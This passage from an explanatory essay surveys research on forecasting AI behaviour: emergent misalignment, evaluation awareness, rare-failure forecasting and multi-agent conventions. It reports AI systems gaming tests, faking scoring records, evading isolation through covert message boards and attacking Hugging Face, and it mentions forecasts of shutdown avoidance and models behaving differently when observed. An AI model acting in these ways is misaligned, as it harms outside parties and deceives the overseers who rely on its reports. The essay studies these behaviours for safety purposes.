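The researchers mixed good and bad data in different proportions and found that the feature's activation had risen substantially when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad. The usual test questions showed no misalignment until the proportion of bad data reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The feature's activation also rose in a model that had learnt to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but other tests found that it had become more deceptive. The feature therefore gave an early warning of misalignment, though the warning came after training.

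OpenAI rewarded metaphors about creatures under a prompt for a "nerdy" persona, and its chatbot began to mention goblins in unrelated conversations. Other habits stay with the prompt under which the model learnt them. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), prompted partly by OpenAI's accident, tested whether the spread of a habit could be forecast. The researchers predicted that a habit would spread further if the prompt left the model's activations close to their usual state. Because a forecast has to be made before training, they first measured the distance from that state for 15 prompts, then trained 120 models on four behaviours. Habits spread less when the distance was greater, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other, so distance accounted for about half of the variation in the first and a third in the second. When they trained a prompt's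 responses to be closer to the default, habits learnt under it later spread more widely, as the theory implies.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity that requires no theory of personas. They fine-tuned five models on bad advice in one subject and measured how often unsafe answers appeared there ($p_{\text{in}}$) and in another subject ($p_{\text{out}}$). Across models and training settings, the results lay close to a line:

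$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. If $\alpha$ were −1 and $\beta$ were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers to 50 per cent of medical questions would give them to 16 per cent of questions about home repairs. If it gave unsafe answers to 84 per cent of medical questions, the figure for home repairs would be 34 per cent.

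Mukherjee and colleagues tested the line by fitting it to four models and predicting the fifth. The predictions typically accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in unsafe answers and 94 per cent of the variation in flattery, but some were clearly wrong. In one model, unsafe advice spread from extreme sports to medicine with a slope of 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Training only the last few layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice, which gives developers a way to limit the spread.

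These successful predictions count against the claim that such effects cannot be forecast. But the line predicts only how far a known behaviour will spread to a subject someone has thought to test. It would not have led anyone to expect that training on bird names would make a model behave as if it were in the nineteenth century. The closest thing to a forecast of that kind is the score of 57 per cent in Ye and colleagues' study, where the model chose from a list of eight behaviours and had no theory to work from.

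Even when a behaviour is known, explanations of it can fail to predict the effects of small details. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tried rephrasing prompts or adding random tokens to them. Neither the shared misalignment direction nor a simple measure of distance predicted how the rate of misaligned answers would change.

### How general the effects are

Two of the journal's referees, reviewing together, noted that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3 per cent of the time or less on 48 further questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues replied that GPT-4.1 had much higher rates on the same questions. They also argued that the exact figure mattered less than the existence of the effect, since a model that tells even a few per cent of users to kill themselves is a serious problem. That is a fair point about safety, but the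 figure matters a good deal for prediction, because an effect that is common in one model and nearly absent in another is hard to forecast for a third.

The same referees thought the result unsurprising. Earlier research had found a single direction in activation space that controls whether models refuse harmful requests, so narrow training might be expected to switch off refusal everywhere. The control experiments are evidence against this explanation. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not volunteer malicious answers to harmless questions. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused harmful requests.

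Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and that researchers can mistake a loss of ability for a change in behaviour. Two models with similar rates can misbehave in different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced misalignment from narrow fine-tuning but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, as OpenAI's team had also reported for about 120 samples of secure code. But much of this rapid recovery depended on the lengths of the responses in the training data, and disappeared when the researchers evened them out.

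*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check whether LoRA explains the results with GPT-4o.

Some effects do not reappear when researchers repeat the training. Ye and colleagues saw this with some of their own datasets, and say that the bird-name researchers had observed it too. However, 72 per cent of Ye and colleagues' datasets had the intended effect on all five other models they tried. The share was only 53 per cent among datasets whose effects the AI auditors had failed to predict.

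Published surprises are also a selected sample, because researchers don't write papers about fine-tuning that has only the expected effect. Five earlier papers reported a total of 90 datasets with surprising side effects. Ye and colleagues added 6,575, but they found them with a search that rewarded surprise. They conclude that such datasets are not rare coincidences. Their search does show that a great many exist, but not how often a company would come across one by accident. Besides the case of OpenAI's goblins, Ye and colleagues mention one such accident, in which business training data made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model.

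To learn how often fine-tuning has unforeseen side effects, researchers would have to pick ordinary fine-tuning datasets at random and run the same broad set of tests before and after training on each. If 300 datasets produced no side effects, the support agent's owner could be fairly confident, by the same reasoning as for her 3,000 refund requests, that fewer than 1 in 100 do. That figure would cover only the side effects someone had thought to test for, and before 2025 few people would have thought to test whether training made a model favour the nineteenth century.

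## How far does behaviour seen in tests carry over to real use?

Testers can also miss a rare failure, even one they have thought of. Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 test requests and finds no harmful answers. The developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 0.3 per cent. But at ten million requests a day, that rate would mean 30,000 harmful answers daily.

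In general, $n$ clean trials give an upper bound of about $3/n$. To be equally confident that the service averages less than one harmful answer a day, the developer would need about 30 million clean trials. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But a model that fails once in 100,000 requests would still pass the 1,000-trial test about 99 per cent of the time, and would then produce 100 harmful answers a day in real use.

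Even the bound of 0.3 per cent requires independent trials. If the 1,000 requests consist of 20 requests, each worded 50 ways, and all the wordings of a request succeed or fail together, the developer has only 20 trials and the bound rises to 14 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the test requests come from the same mix as the real ones. Even when the wording matches, real use can differ from a test because the model may detect signs that it is being tested, and because it may have to interact with other models in real use.

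### Forecasting rare failures

A query that gets a safe answer in a pass-or-fail test might get a harmful one on another attempt, and the test doesn't show how likely that is. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this likelihood to forecast failures before anyone has seen them. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is producing a particular piece of text, researchers can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model gives to each token, even if the model never produces the text. They can therefore measure a one-in-a-million chance for a query that looks safe in an ordinary test.

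Much of the danger usually lies in the few worst queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, suggests how $Q(n)$ should grow:

$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Jones and colleagues estimate the constants $a$ (which is negative) and $b$ from the ten worst queries in the test. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose $Q$ is $10^{-6}$ for one query in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for one in 1,000, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If that rate holds, $Q$ will be about 0.2 per cent for one query in 10,000 and 1.7 per cent for one in 100,000. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries could therefore anticipate problems at 100,000.

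To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to make a model explain how to produce it. For four Claude models, they used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. On average the forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

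A risk estimate that is off by a factor of ten may still help a developer decide whether to release a model, though that error would be too large for an engineer designing a bridge. The estimate can still distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, which a clean pass-or-fail test can't do.

The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They used multiple-choice questions and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Forecasts matter most when no test prompt has made the bad choice more likely than not. In those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points, a smaller advantage. A model's choice between two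 written options may also differ from what it does when it can act.

Small risks can add up over many queries, even if no single query is especially risky. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their data too, and forecast the combined risk for up to 500,000 queries.

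The method has not been checked at the scale of a large service. Most of the experiments extrapolated by at most about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 tests to ten million requests is a ten-thousandfold jump. The straight line may well continue that far, but testing it would cost too much. The researchers also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. In real use, attackers who fail will change their approach and users will find new uses for the model, so a line fitted to this month's queries may not predict the worst of next month's.

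### Whether models recognise tests

The signs that a model is being tested can be obvious, such as a tidy exam question or a fictional company with implausibly careless staff. Researchers call a model's ability to notice these signs *evaluation awareness*. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues were the first to measure it systematically. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use.

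The earlier study scored models' answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The study's best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). That paper's newer benchmark, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, covered 12 models and 746 transcripts. Scores on it ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

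These scores partly reflect how the researchers built the comparison. Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's real conversations, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's as looking most like real use. If a study's real conversations came mostly from Claude and its tests from other models, a judge could separate them by writing style alone. The wording of the questions also affects the scores. A set of questions chosen because it worked well for one model lowered other models' scores by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models in the study.

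Researchers with access to a model's weights can look in its activations for a signal that it distinguishes tests from real use. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that this signal changes predictably with model size. But a probe, a classifier trained on activations, may detect a request's format rather than its purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a standard probe labelled 94.5 per cent of real requests as tests once they had been rewritten to look like benchmark questions, because it had learnt to detect multiple-choice layouts. When the training examples included tests and real requests in both formats, the error fell to 7.2 per cent. So the activations did contain information about a request's purpose that the original probe had not detected.

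Models also sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably in a test. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report released with the model in June 2026, Anthropic says that the model did this significantly more often than earlier models. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, Anthropic says that the model's evaluation awareness is "not always verbalized", so it introduced further ways to measure it. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported "some concerning hints". A critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argued that the card underestimated the problem, and that the models used as evaluators came largely from the same family as Opus 4.8 and might share its blind spots.

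Reported rates of evaluation awareness can differ widely for a single model. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10 to 15 per cent of behavioural audits, while Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20 to 80 per cent during its training. Readers can't treat either figure as the model's general rate without knowing which scenarios produced it.

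### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and behave exactly as it would have done anyway. Suppose it suspects a test in a share $r$ of tests and, wrongly, in a share $s$ of real conversations. If its failure rate is $f_a$ when it suspects a test and $f_u$ when it does not, then

$$f_{\text{test}} = r f_a + (1-r) f_u, \qquad f_{\text{use}} = s f_a + (1-s) f_u$$

If the model fails equally often whether or not it suspects a test ($f_a = f_u$), its ability to recognise tests makes no difference. But it might fail 0.1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 2 per cent when it does not. If it suspects 80 per cent of tests and 20 per cent of real conversations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88, it fails 0.48 per cent of the time in tests and 1.62 per cent in real use. At these recognition rates, a test can understate the real failure rate by a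 factor of four at most. If the model correctly identified 99 per cent of both tests and real conversations, the factor could reach 99.

Tests and real conversations also differ in subject and difficulty, so a gap between their failure rates doesn't prove that the model's recognition of the test caused it. Comparing test runs in which the model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't has a similar flaw, since the most far-fetched scenarios may provoke both suspicion and unusual behaviour. To isolate the effect of suspicion, researchers have to change it while keeping the request the same.

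In *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models*, Knecht and colleagues inserted a remark about being tested into the written reasoning of eight open-weight reasoning models, or removed one that was there, and let the models continue. The models' answers changed little. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 per cent in how readily they complied with requests depending on whether they seemed to be under observation.

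Evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests the opposite. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, described an experiment from that model's system card. Anthropic's researchers suppressed features in the model's activations that had strengthened during alignment training and seemed to represent fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

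These results are compatible. Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning leaves any unwritten suspicion of being tested in place, and the open-weight models may differ from Claude. Suppressing a feature does affect unwritten suspicion, but it may also change other things, such as the model's ability to tell fiction from fact, and that might worsen behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests. A good control is to suppress unrelated features by the same amount and check whether misbehaviour rises as much.

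Models don't always behave better when they suspect they are being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models which detect a test may comply *more* readily with harmful requests if no real consequences seem likely. Test results can therefore overstate a danger as well as understate it. If developers find that a model recognises their tests, they need to check the scores further before they can know in which direction to correct them.

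### Conventions in groups of models

Most tests examine one model at a time. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied how copies of a model interact. In each round of their game, two agents from a group of 24 each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its own last five rounds, but the prompt did not mention a group.

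Every group settled on a single letter with all four models tested, and three of the models got there within about 15 rounds per agent. Groups of 200 also agreed. The game did not reward agreement across the whole group, so the result was emergent in the sense that local interactions produced a global pattern. It was still predictable, because a simple mathematical model of the game, developed years earlier, matched the course of events well.

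Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, although all the letters were equally good. When the whole alphabet was available, groups chose A because single agents overwhelmingly preferred it. When they had only ten letters to choose from, not including A, single agents running on Llama-2-70b-Chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no statistically detectable preference on their first move, but their groups still favoured certain letters.

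To find out why, the researchers reduced the list to two letters and examined the choices round by round. In one example, an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time. An agent with the two letters swapped in its history chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. If the agents had treated the letters alike, the two figures would have been equal. The small advantage for M made later successes with M more likely, and agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just succeeded.

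So single agents did not show the bias before they had any history, but a tester who gave one agent the right invented history would have found it without running a group. With two letters, there are four possible outcomes per round and 1,024 histories of five rounds, which is few enough to check. With ten letters, there are 100 outcomes per round and ten billion histories, so the practical way to find out which histories arise is to run the group.

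Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its result. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that when asked, the models all took it for a two-player game. The best strategy in such a game is to stick with the first letter that works, and if every agent had done so, the group would have split between many letters. The models also couldn't have learned from training data which letter should win, because the experimenters chose the list. In some groups running on Llama-3.1-70B, the agents abandoned a letter they had agreed on and switched to a stronger one.

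This is a convincing answer to the claim that the agents followed a script. It matters less for prediction, because a developer who tested only first moves would have mispredicted the group's behaviour whether or not the models had read about the game.

The researchers also added agents that always played a rival letter. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the group switched to that letter. The number needed depended on which letter the group had been playing, so an observer could not have predicted whether the group would switch just by counting the added agents.

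### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents formed by accident. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

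About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw, and the agents stuck on these had begun looking for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face to look for files that might show how the scoring program worked.

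The agents knew they were in a test but still behaved badly. They believed the scorer would read their records to check how they had reached the answer, so they put a great deal of work into faking those records. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so a forecaster who knew the real scoring rule would have missed the main reason for the agents' behaviour.

The agents also organised themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own score but help the other agents. A lone agent could not have done some of these experiments, because it would have had nobody to report the result to. METR thinks the group reached several goals that no single agent of similar ability was likely to reach alone, although it found it hard to judge how difficult some of them were.

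Tests of single agents could still have revealed part of this. Testers could have given a lone agent an impossible task and recorded whether it tried to cheat, or shown it a copy of the message board and recorded whether it joined in. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part, even though they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes one agent that judged the plan malicious and decided not to participate. If lone agents joined at anything like the 90 per cent rate, ten trials would have been plenty to detect the behaviour.

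But somebody would have had to think of the message board first. Suppose only one agent in 1,000 would start one. A test of 100 isolated agents would miss this behaviour 90 per cent of the time, while a run of 20,000 agents would include about 20 that would start a board. Once the board exists, the other agents' behaviour depends on how they respond to it, and hardly at all on how rarely they would have started one. A rare action by one agent can therefore become common behaviour in a group, so an average over single agents is a poor guide to what the group will do.

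There had been earlier signs in groups of agents. METR notes that OpenAI itself reported agents using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. METR's investigation did not cover those episodes, so it does not establish who had noticed them. Even so, one of the investigators titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Her surprise is one person's reaction and not a scored forecast, but she has spent a long time thinking about what AI agents might do.

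The reconstruction is uncertain. The investigators had six days to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents to read most of them. These AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, and METR found that they often sided with the agent they were reading about. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents in the incident had falsified, though the cases METR found were small and obvious. OpenAI had withdrawn the internal model behind the other 95 per cent of the agents, so the investigators could not test how it would have behaved alone.

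### Learning from real use

Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, argues that developers need to study models in real use, because benchmarks tend to cover only abilities someone already knows about and a whole workplace is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. He does not think forecasts by expert panels can make up for these limits, because they are partly speculative. He gives the example of a New York schools laboratory that tried language models on lesson planning. Such a trial can reveal things that do not depend on the model alone, such as whether teachers find the plans useful and which rules the school needs.

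Developers can limit the risk by releasing a model in stages. If a service with ten million requests a day sends 1 per cent of them to a new model, it collects a million real requests in ten days. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to three in a million, or 30 failures a day at full scale, compared with 30,000 after the test of 1,000. Choosing the requests at random also allows a fair comparison with the old model, which informal trials often lack. But if the true rate were 0.3 per cent, those ten days would produce 3,000 harmful answers. A small release may also miss effects that appear only when most of the other agents a model interacts with are copies of itself.

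Tests built from past conversations avoid exposing users to the new model. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025 to take a real conversation, remove the assistant's last reply and have the new model write another, so that the requests are exactly what people typed. Li and colleagues found that such conversations still carry traces of the original model, even after the last nine messages have been replaced. Judges still rated conversations that began with Claude as more like real use than the others. The method therefore doesn't produce a neutral sample of the new model's own conversations, but this finding doesn't show that models recognise the resulting conversations as tests.

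The harder limitation is that a replayed conversation stops at the new model's first reply. A real customer who got a different reply would have written something different next, and an agent's actions would have changed the database it was working on. The owner of a support agent could learn a lot about its single replies by running last month's messages through next month's model. She would learn much less about how it handles a refund that takes ten steps, and nothing about tricks customers have not yet discovered.

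Monitoring after release covers new uses as they appear. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among recent requests, which could warn a developer before the first failure and correct the forecast as the mix of requests changes. Someone still has to define what counts as a failure. Detectors also make mistakes. If one request in a million fails and a detector wrongly flags one in 1,000, a service with ten million requests a day gets about ten real failures among 10,000 false alarms. A second, more careful check can separate the real failures from the false alarms, but it can be expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to read the Hugging Face transcripts.

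The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes proposals to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and to ask whether the developer's fix addresses the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. A developer who learned which training caused the misbehaviour could also look for it in other models trained the same way.

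Mollen also warns that the people who bear the risks of real-world research may not be those who benefit from it, and that companies may keep what they learn to themselves. These problems matter less when a failure is easy to notice and undo. If the support agent wrongly refuses a customer a refund in the first week, its owner can compensate the customer and correct the agent. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test, and nobody could undo the break-in after learning from it.

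## How well can the behaviour of learned systems be predicted today?

Some failures, like the break-in at Hugging Face, cannot be undone, so people who deploy AI systems need forecasts as well as accounts of what went wrong. Several forecasting methods now have track records, though they predict different things, from a model's answer to one question to the year a test score will pass a given level. To judge a track record, we need to know what was predicted, how far ahead, and how well a simpler method would have done.

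### Predicting single answers

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly by comparing what the question demands with what the model can do. They gathered 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and had GPT-4o rate each one from 0 to 5 on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each question also has a separate score for how hard its answer is to guess.

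As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$, which means one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The researchers did not calibrate this rule on real populations, but they compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of five of the paper's authors and found good agreement.

The next step is to run a model on the questions and measure how its success falls as the demands rise. For each level on a scale, the researchers count only questions whose other demands are no higher, so that a hard piece of logic doesn't pass for a gap in chemistry. They then fit an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

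$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(d-a)}}$$

where $d$ is the level of demand, $k$ is the steepness of the curve, and $a$ is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If $k$ were 1, it would answer 79 per cent of questions correctly at level 3 and 33 per cent at level 5.

A model's profile across the 18 abilities can explain scores that otherwise look contradictory. A small DeepSeek model scores 90.5 per cent on GSM8K and 13.3 per cent on the hard version of OlymMATH, although both are meant to test mathematical reasoning. The model's quantitative ability is 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2, while the hard OlymMATH questions require 4 or 5 on some scales.

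For each model, the researchers train a separate random forest, a program that combines the results of many simple decision trees. It learns from the ratings and the model's past answers to estimate the probability of success on a new question, without running the model on that question or looking at the model's weights.

The researchers score these forecasts by AUROC, which here is the chance that the forecaster gives a higher rating to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. The table's figures come from the preprint that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) released a year earlier. They are averages over 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

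| Forecast based on | Familiar tasks | Withheld tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.839 | 0.810 |
| A Llama model fine-tuned on the questions | 0.840 | 0.788 |
| Numerical summaries of the wording | 0.805 | 0.740 |
| The model's average accuracy | 0.500 | 0.500 |

When the researchers withheld whole benchmarks, the score of the forecaster based on rated demands fell to 0.75, and the scores of the two other trained forecasters fell much further. The predicted probabilities stayed fairly well calibrated, differing from the actual success rates on average by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on withheld benchmarks.

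Suppose the owner of the support agent used a forecaster like this to send the riskiest requests to her staff, and that its scores followed two bell curves of equal width, one for requests the agent would handle correctly and one for the rest. If she let a fifth of the requests the agent would have handled correctly go to staff, she would catch 71 per cent of its failures at an AUROC of 0.84 and 54 per cent at 0.75. With only the agent's average score, she would catch 20 per cent. The forecaster is a real improvement, but at 0.75 nearly half of the failures would still reach customers.

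On withheld benchmarks, the drop was larger for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer (0.05 to 0.11), than for the others (0.01 to 0.06). Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to gaps in the question set. It lacks many combinations of demands, and few of its questions are too hard for the best models, so a forecaster has too few of their failures to learn from. They expect better coverage to remove most of the drop, which is plausible but untested. The problem has presumably grown since, because the newest models they studied are now old.

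Microsoft reports on its ADeLe web page that the method is about 88 per cent accurate on new tasks for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The closest figures in the preprint are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for familiar tasks, which fall to 0.85 and 0.84 on withheld tasks. An AUROC also doesn't measure the share of forecasts that are correct. GPT-4o answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly, so someone who always predicted success would be right 71 per cent of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

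This is still the closest result so far to evidence that would count against the 2023 claim, since the forecasts concern individual inputs and some of the conditions were new. But the researchers excluded tasks with several valid answers or long written responses, so every question has one agreed answer. They suggest adding scales for a model's propensities and values, which would come closer to what people mean by behaviour. The forecasts also apply to a model that has already answered thousands of questions. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, which could reduce the testing needed, but even a short test cannot be given to a model still in training.

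### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers would also like to know what an experiment will show before they pay for it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this can be done, using pairs of methods that a published paper had compared, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The forecaster reads a description of both methods and predicts which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method appeared after June 2024, when the training data of the study's main model, GPT-4.1, ended. The forecasts therefore reach up to about a year ahead.

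GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool for searching earlier papers, it scored 77 per cent. The same fine-tuning raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 45 to 54 per cent, so the examples seem to help mainly when a model already has substantial knowledge of recent research.

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than guessing, but a model that guessed independently each time would score only 25 per cent under their method. They gave each model every pair twice, in opposite orders, and gave no credit if its two answers disagreed. A score of 52 per cent could therefore reflect a little knowledge combined with frequent inconsistency, or a consistent preference for some irrelevant feature.

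A paper's new method usually beats the older ones it is compared with, so a system could also score well on published results by simply picking the newer method. The researchers checked for this by comparing the system's accuracy on pairs where the newer method won with its accuracy on pairs where the older one won, and the two were similar. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods did not lead the system to favour them. It was slightly biased towards longer descriptions.

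Twenty-five human experts tried 45 of the pairs, all about language models. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), while the system was right on 29 (64.4 per cent). With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50 to 77 per cent. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the experts found the task very hard, but weaker evidence of how far ahead the system is.

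On average, an expert sided with the majority 75 per cent of the time. Five people tossing coins would do so 69 per cent of the time, because each person's own toss counts towards the majority. So the experts shared some expectations about which kinds of method work, but those expectations did not help them on these pairs. Machine-learning researchers also did only a little better than guessing when they read fine-tuning data and predicted its side effects.

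The system then scored 63.6 per cent on 35 unpublished ideas that other researchers had already tested. These ideas are a better check than published pairs because none of their results were online, and the score suggests that 77 per cent is too high an estimate for unpublished ideas.

Later work suggests that such foresight comes mainly from experience. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models matched or beat leading ones at a similar task, though only for research on language. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) covers more than 2,600 records of experiments in nine research settings. Giving models lessons from earlier experiments in a setting raised the correlation between their predicted ranking of new experiments and the true ranking by 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.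 Across 13 models, this could help more than switching to another model or letting the same one reason for longer. Lessons from one setting also helped in others.

### Errors about pace and errors about kind

Forecasts about AI as a whole often predict when AI systems will pass a known test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a regular panel of experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public predicted how the growing use of AI would affect AI research and the leading technology companies.

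Forecasts of future AI capabilities vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports predictions of when a model will succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median prediction was 2028 among superforecasters, who are generalists with good forecasting records, 2030 among experts in the field, and 2037 among members of the public.

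Even a good median forecast should turn out too late about half the time, so one result that arrives earlier than forecast is weak evidence of bias. Detecting a bias takes many independent questions, and benchmark results are a poor source of these because a single strong model can raise the scores on all of them in the same month. We also do not know how well accuracy over a year or two predicts accuracy over longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, about a large tournament on existential risk, lists this among the questions that the tournament's forecasts for 2030 should help to answer.

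When forecasters are asked when an AI system will pass a particular test, they can only be wrong about the timing, because the person who wrote the question has already chosen the ability and the test. An expert who says 2030 for something that happens in 2027 has only the date wrong. Similarly, someone forecasting how often a model will give a named kind of harmful answer can get the rate wrong, but doesn't have to identify the behaviour.

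Forecasters make an error about kind when they fail to think of a behaviour at all. For example, nobody had asked when models would adopt nineteenth-century views after learning old bird names, so no forecaster gave a date that was too late. A panel's score can't reveal such errors, because it covers only the questions they were asked. Forecasters could answer 100 questions about benchmarks perfectly and fail to foresee the message board that OpenAI's agents set up, with no effect on their score.

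Broader questions can turn some errors about kind into errors about pace. For example, someone could have asked in January 2026 whether any developer would report within a year that its agents had attacked an outside company during a test. A forecaster could answer that without imagining a message board. But broader questions lose detail, as any coarse-graining does, and OpenAI could not have learned from a "yes" what to look for. Errors about pace can also cause errors about kind. A developer who doesn't expect agents to be able to break into a company until 2030 has little reason to ask in 2026 what they might do with that ability.

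### The case for a theory of deep learning

All of these methods extrapolate from past results. A theory that explained how training shapes a network might predict things nobody has yet observed. Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that such a theory is emerging, and they call it "learning mechanics" by analogy with physics. They think the obstacle is complexity, not opacity, because researchers already have the equations that govern training and can measure every quantity in them.

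Their best evidence is a set of regularities in large-scale quantities. Scaling laws for the loss are the most famous. Another concerns the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply it bends as the weights change. Take a network with a single weight $w$ and a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}sw^2$, where $s$ is the curvature. Each training step subtracts the slope, $sw$, multiplied by the step size $\eta$:

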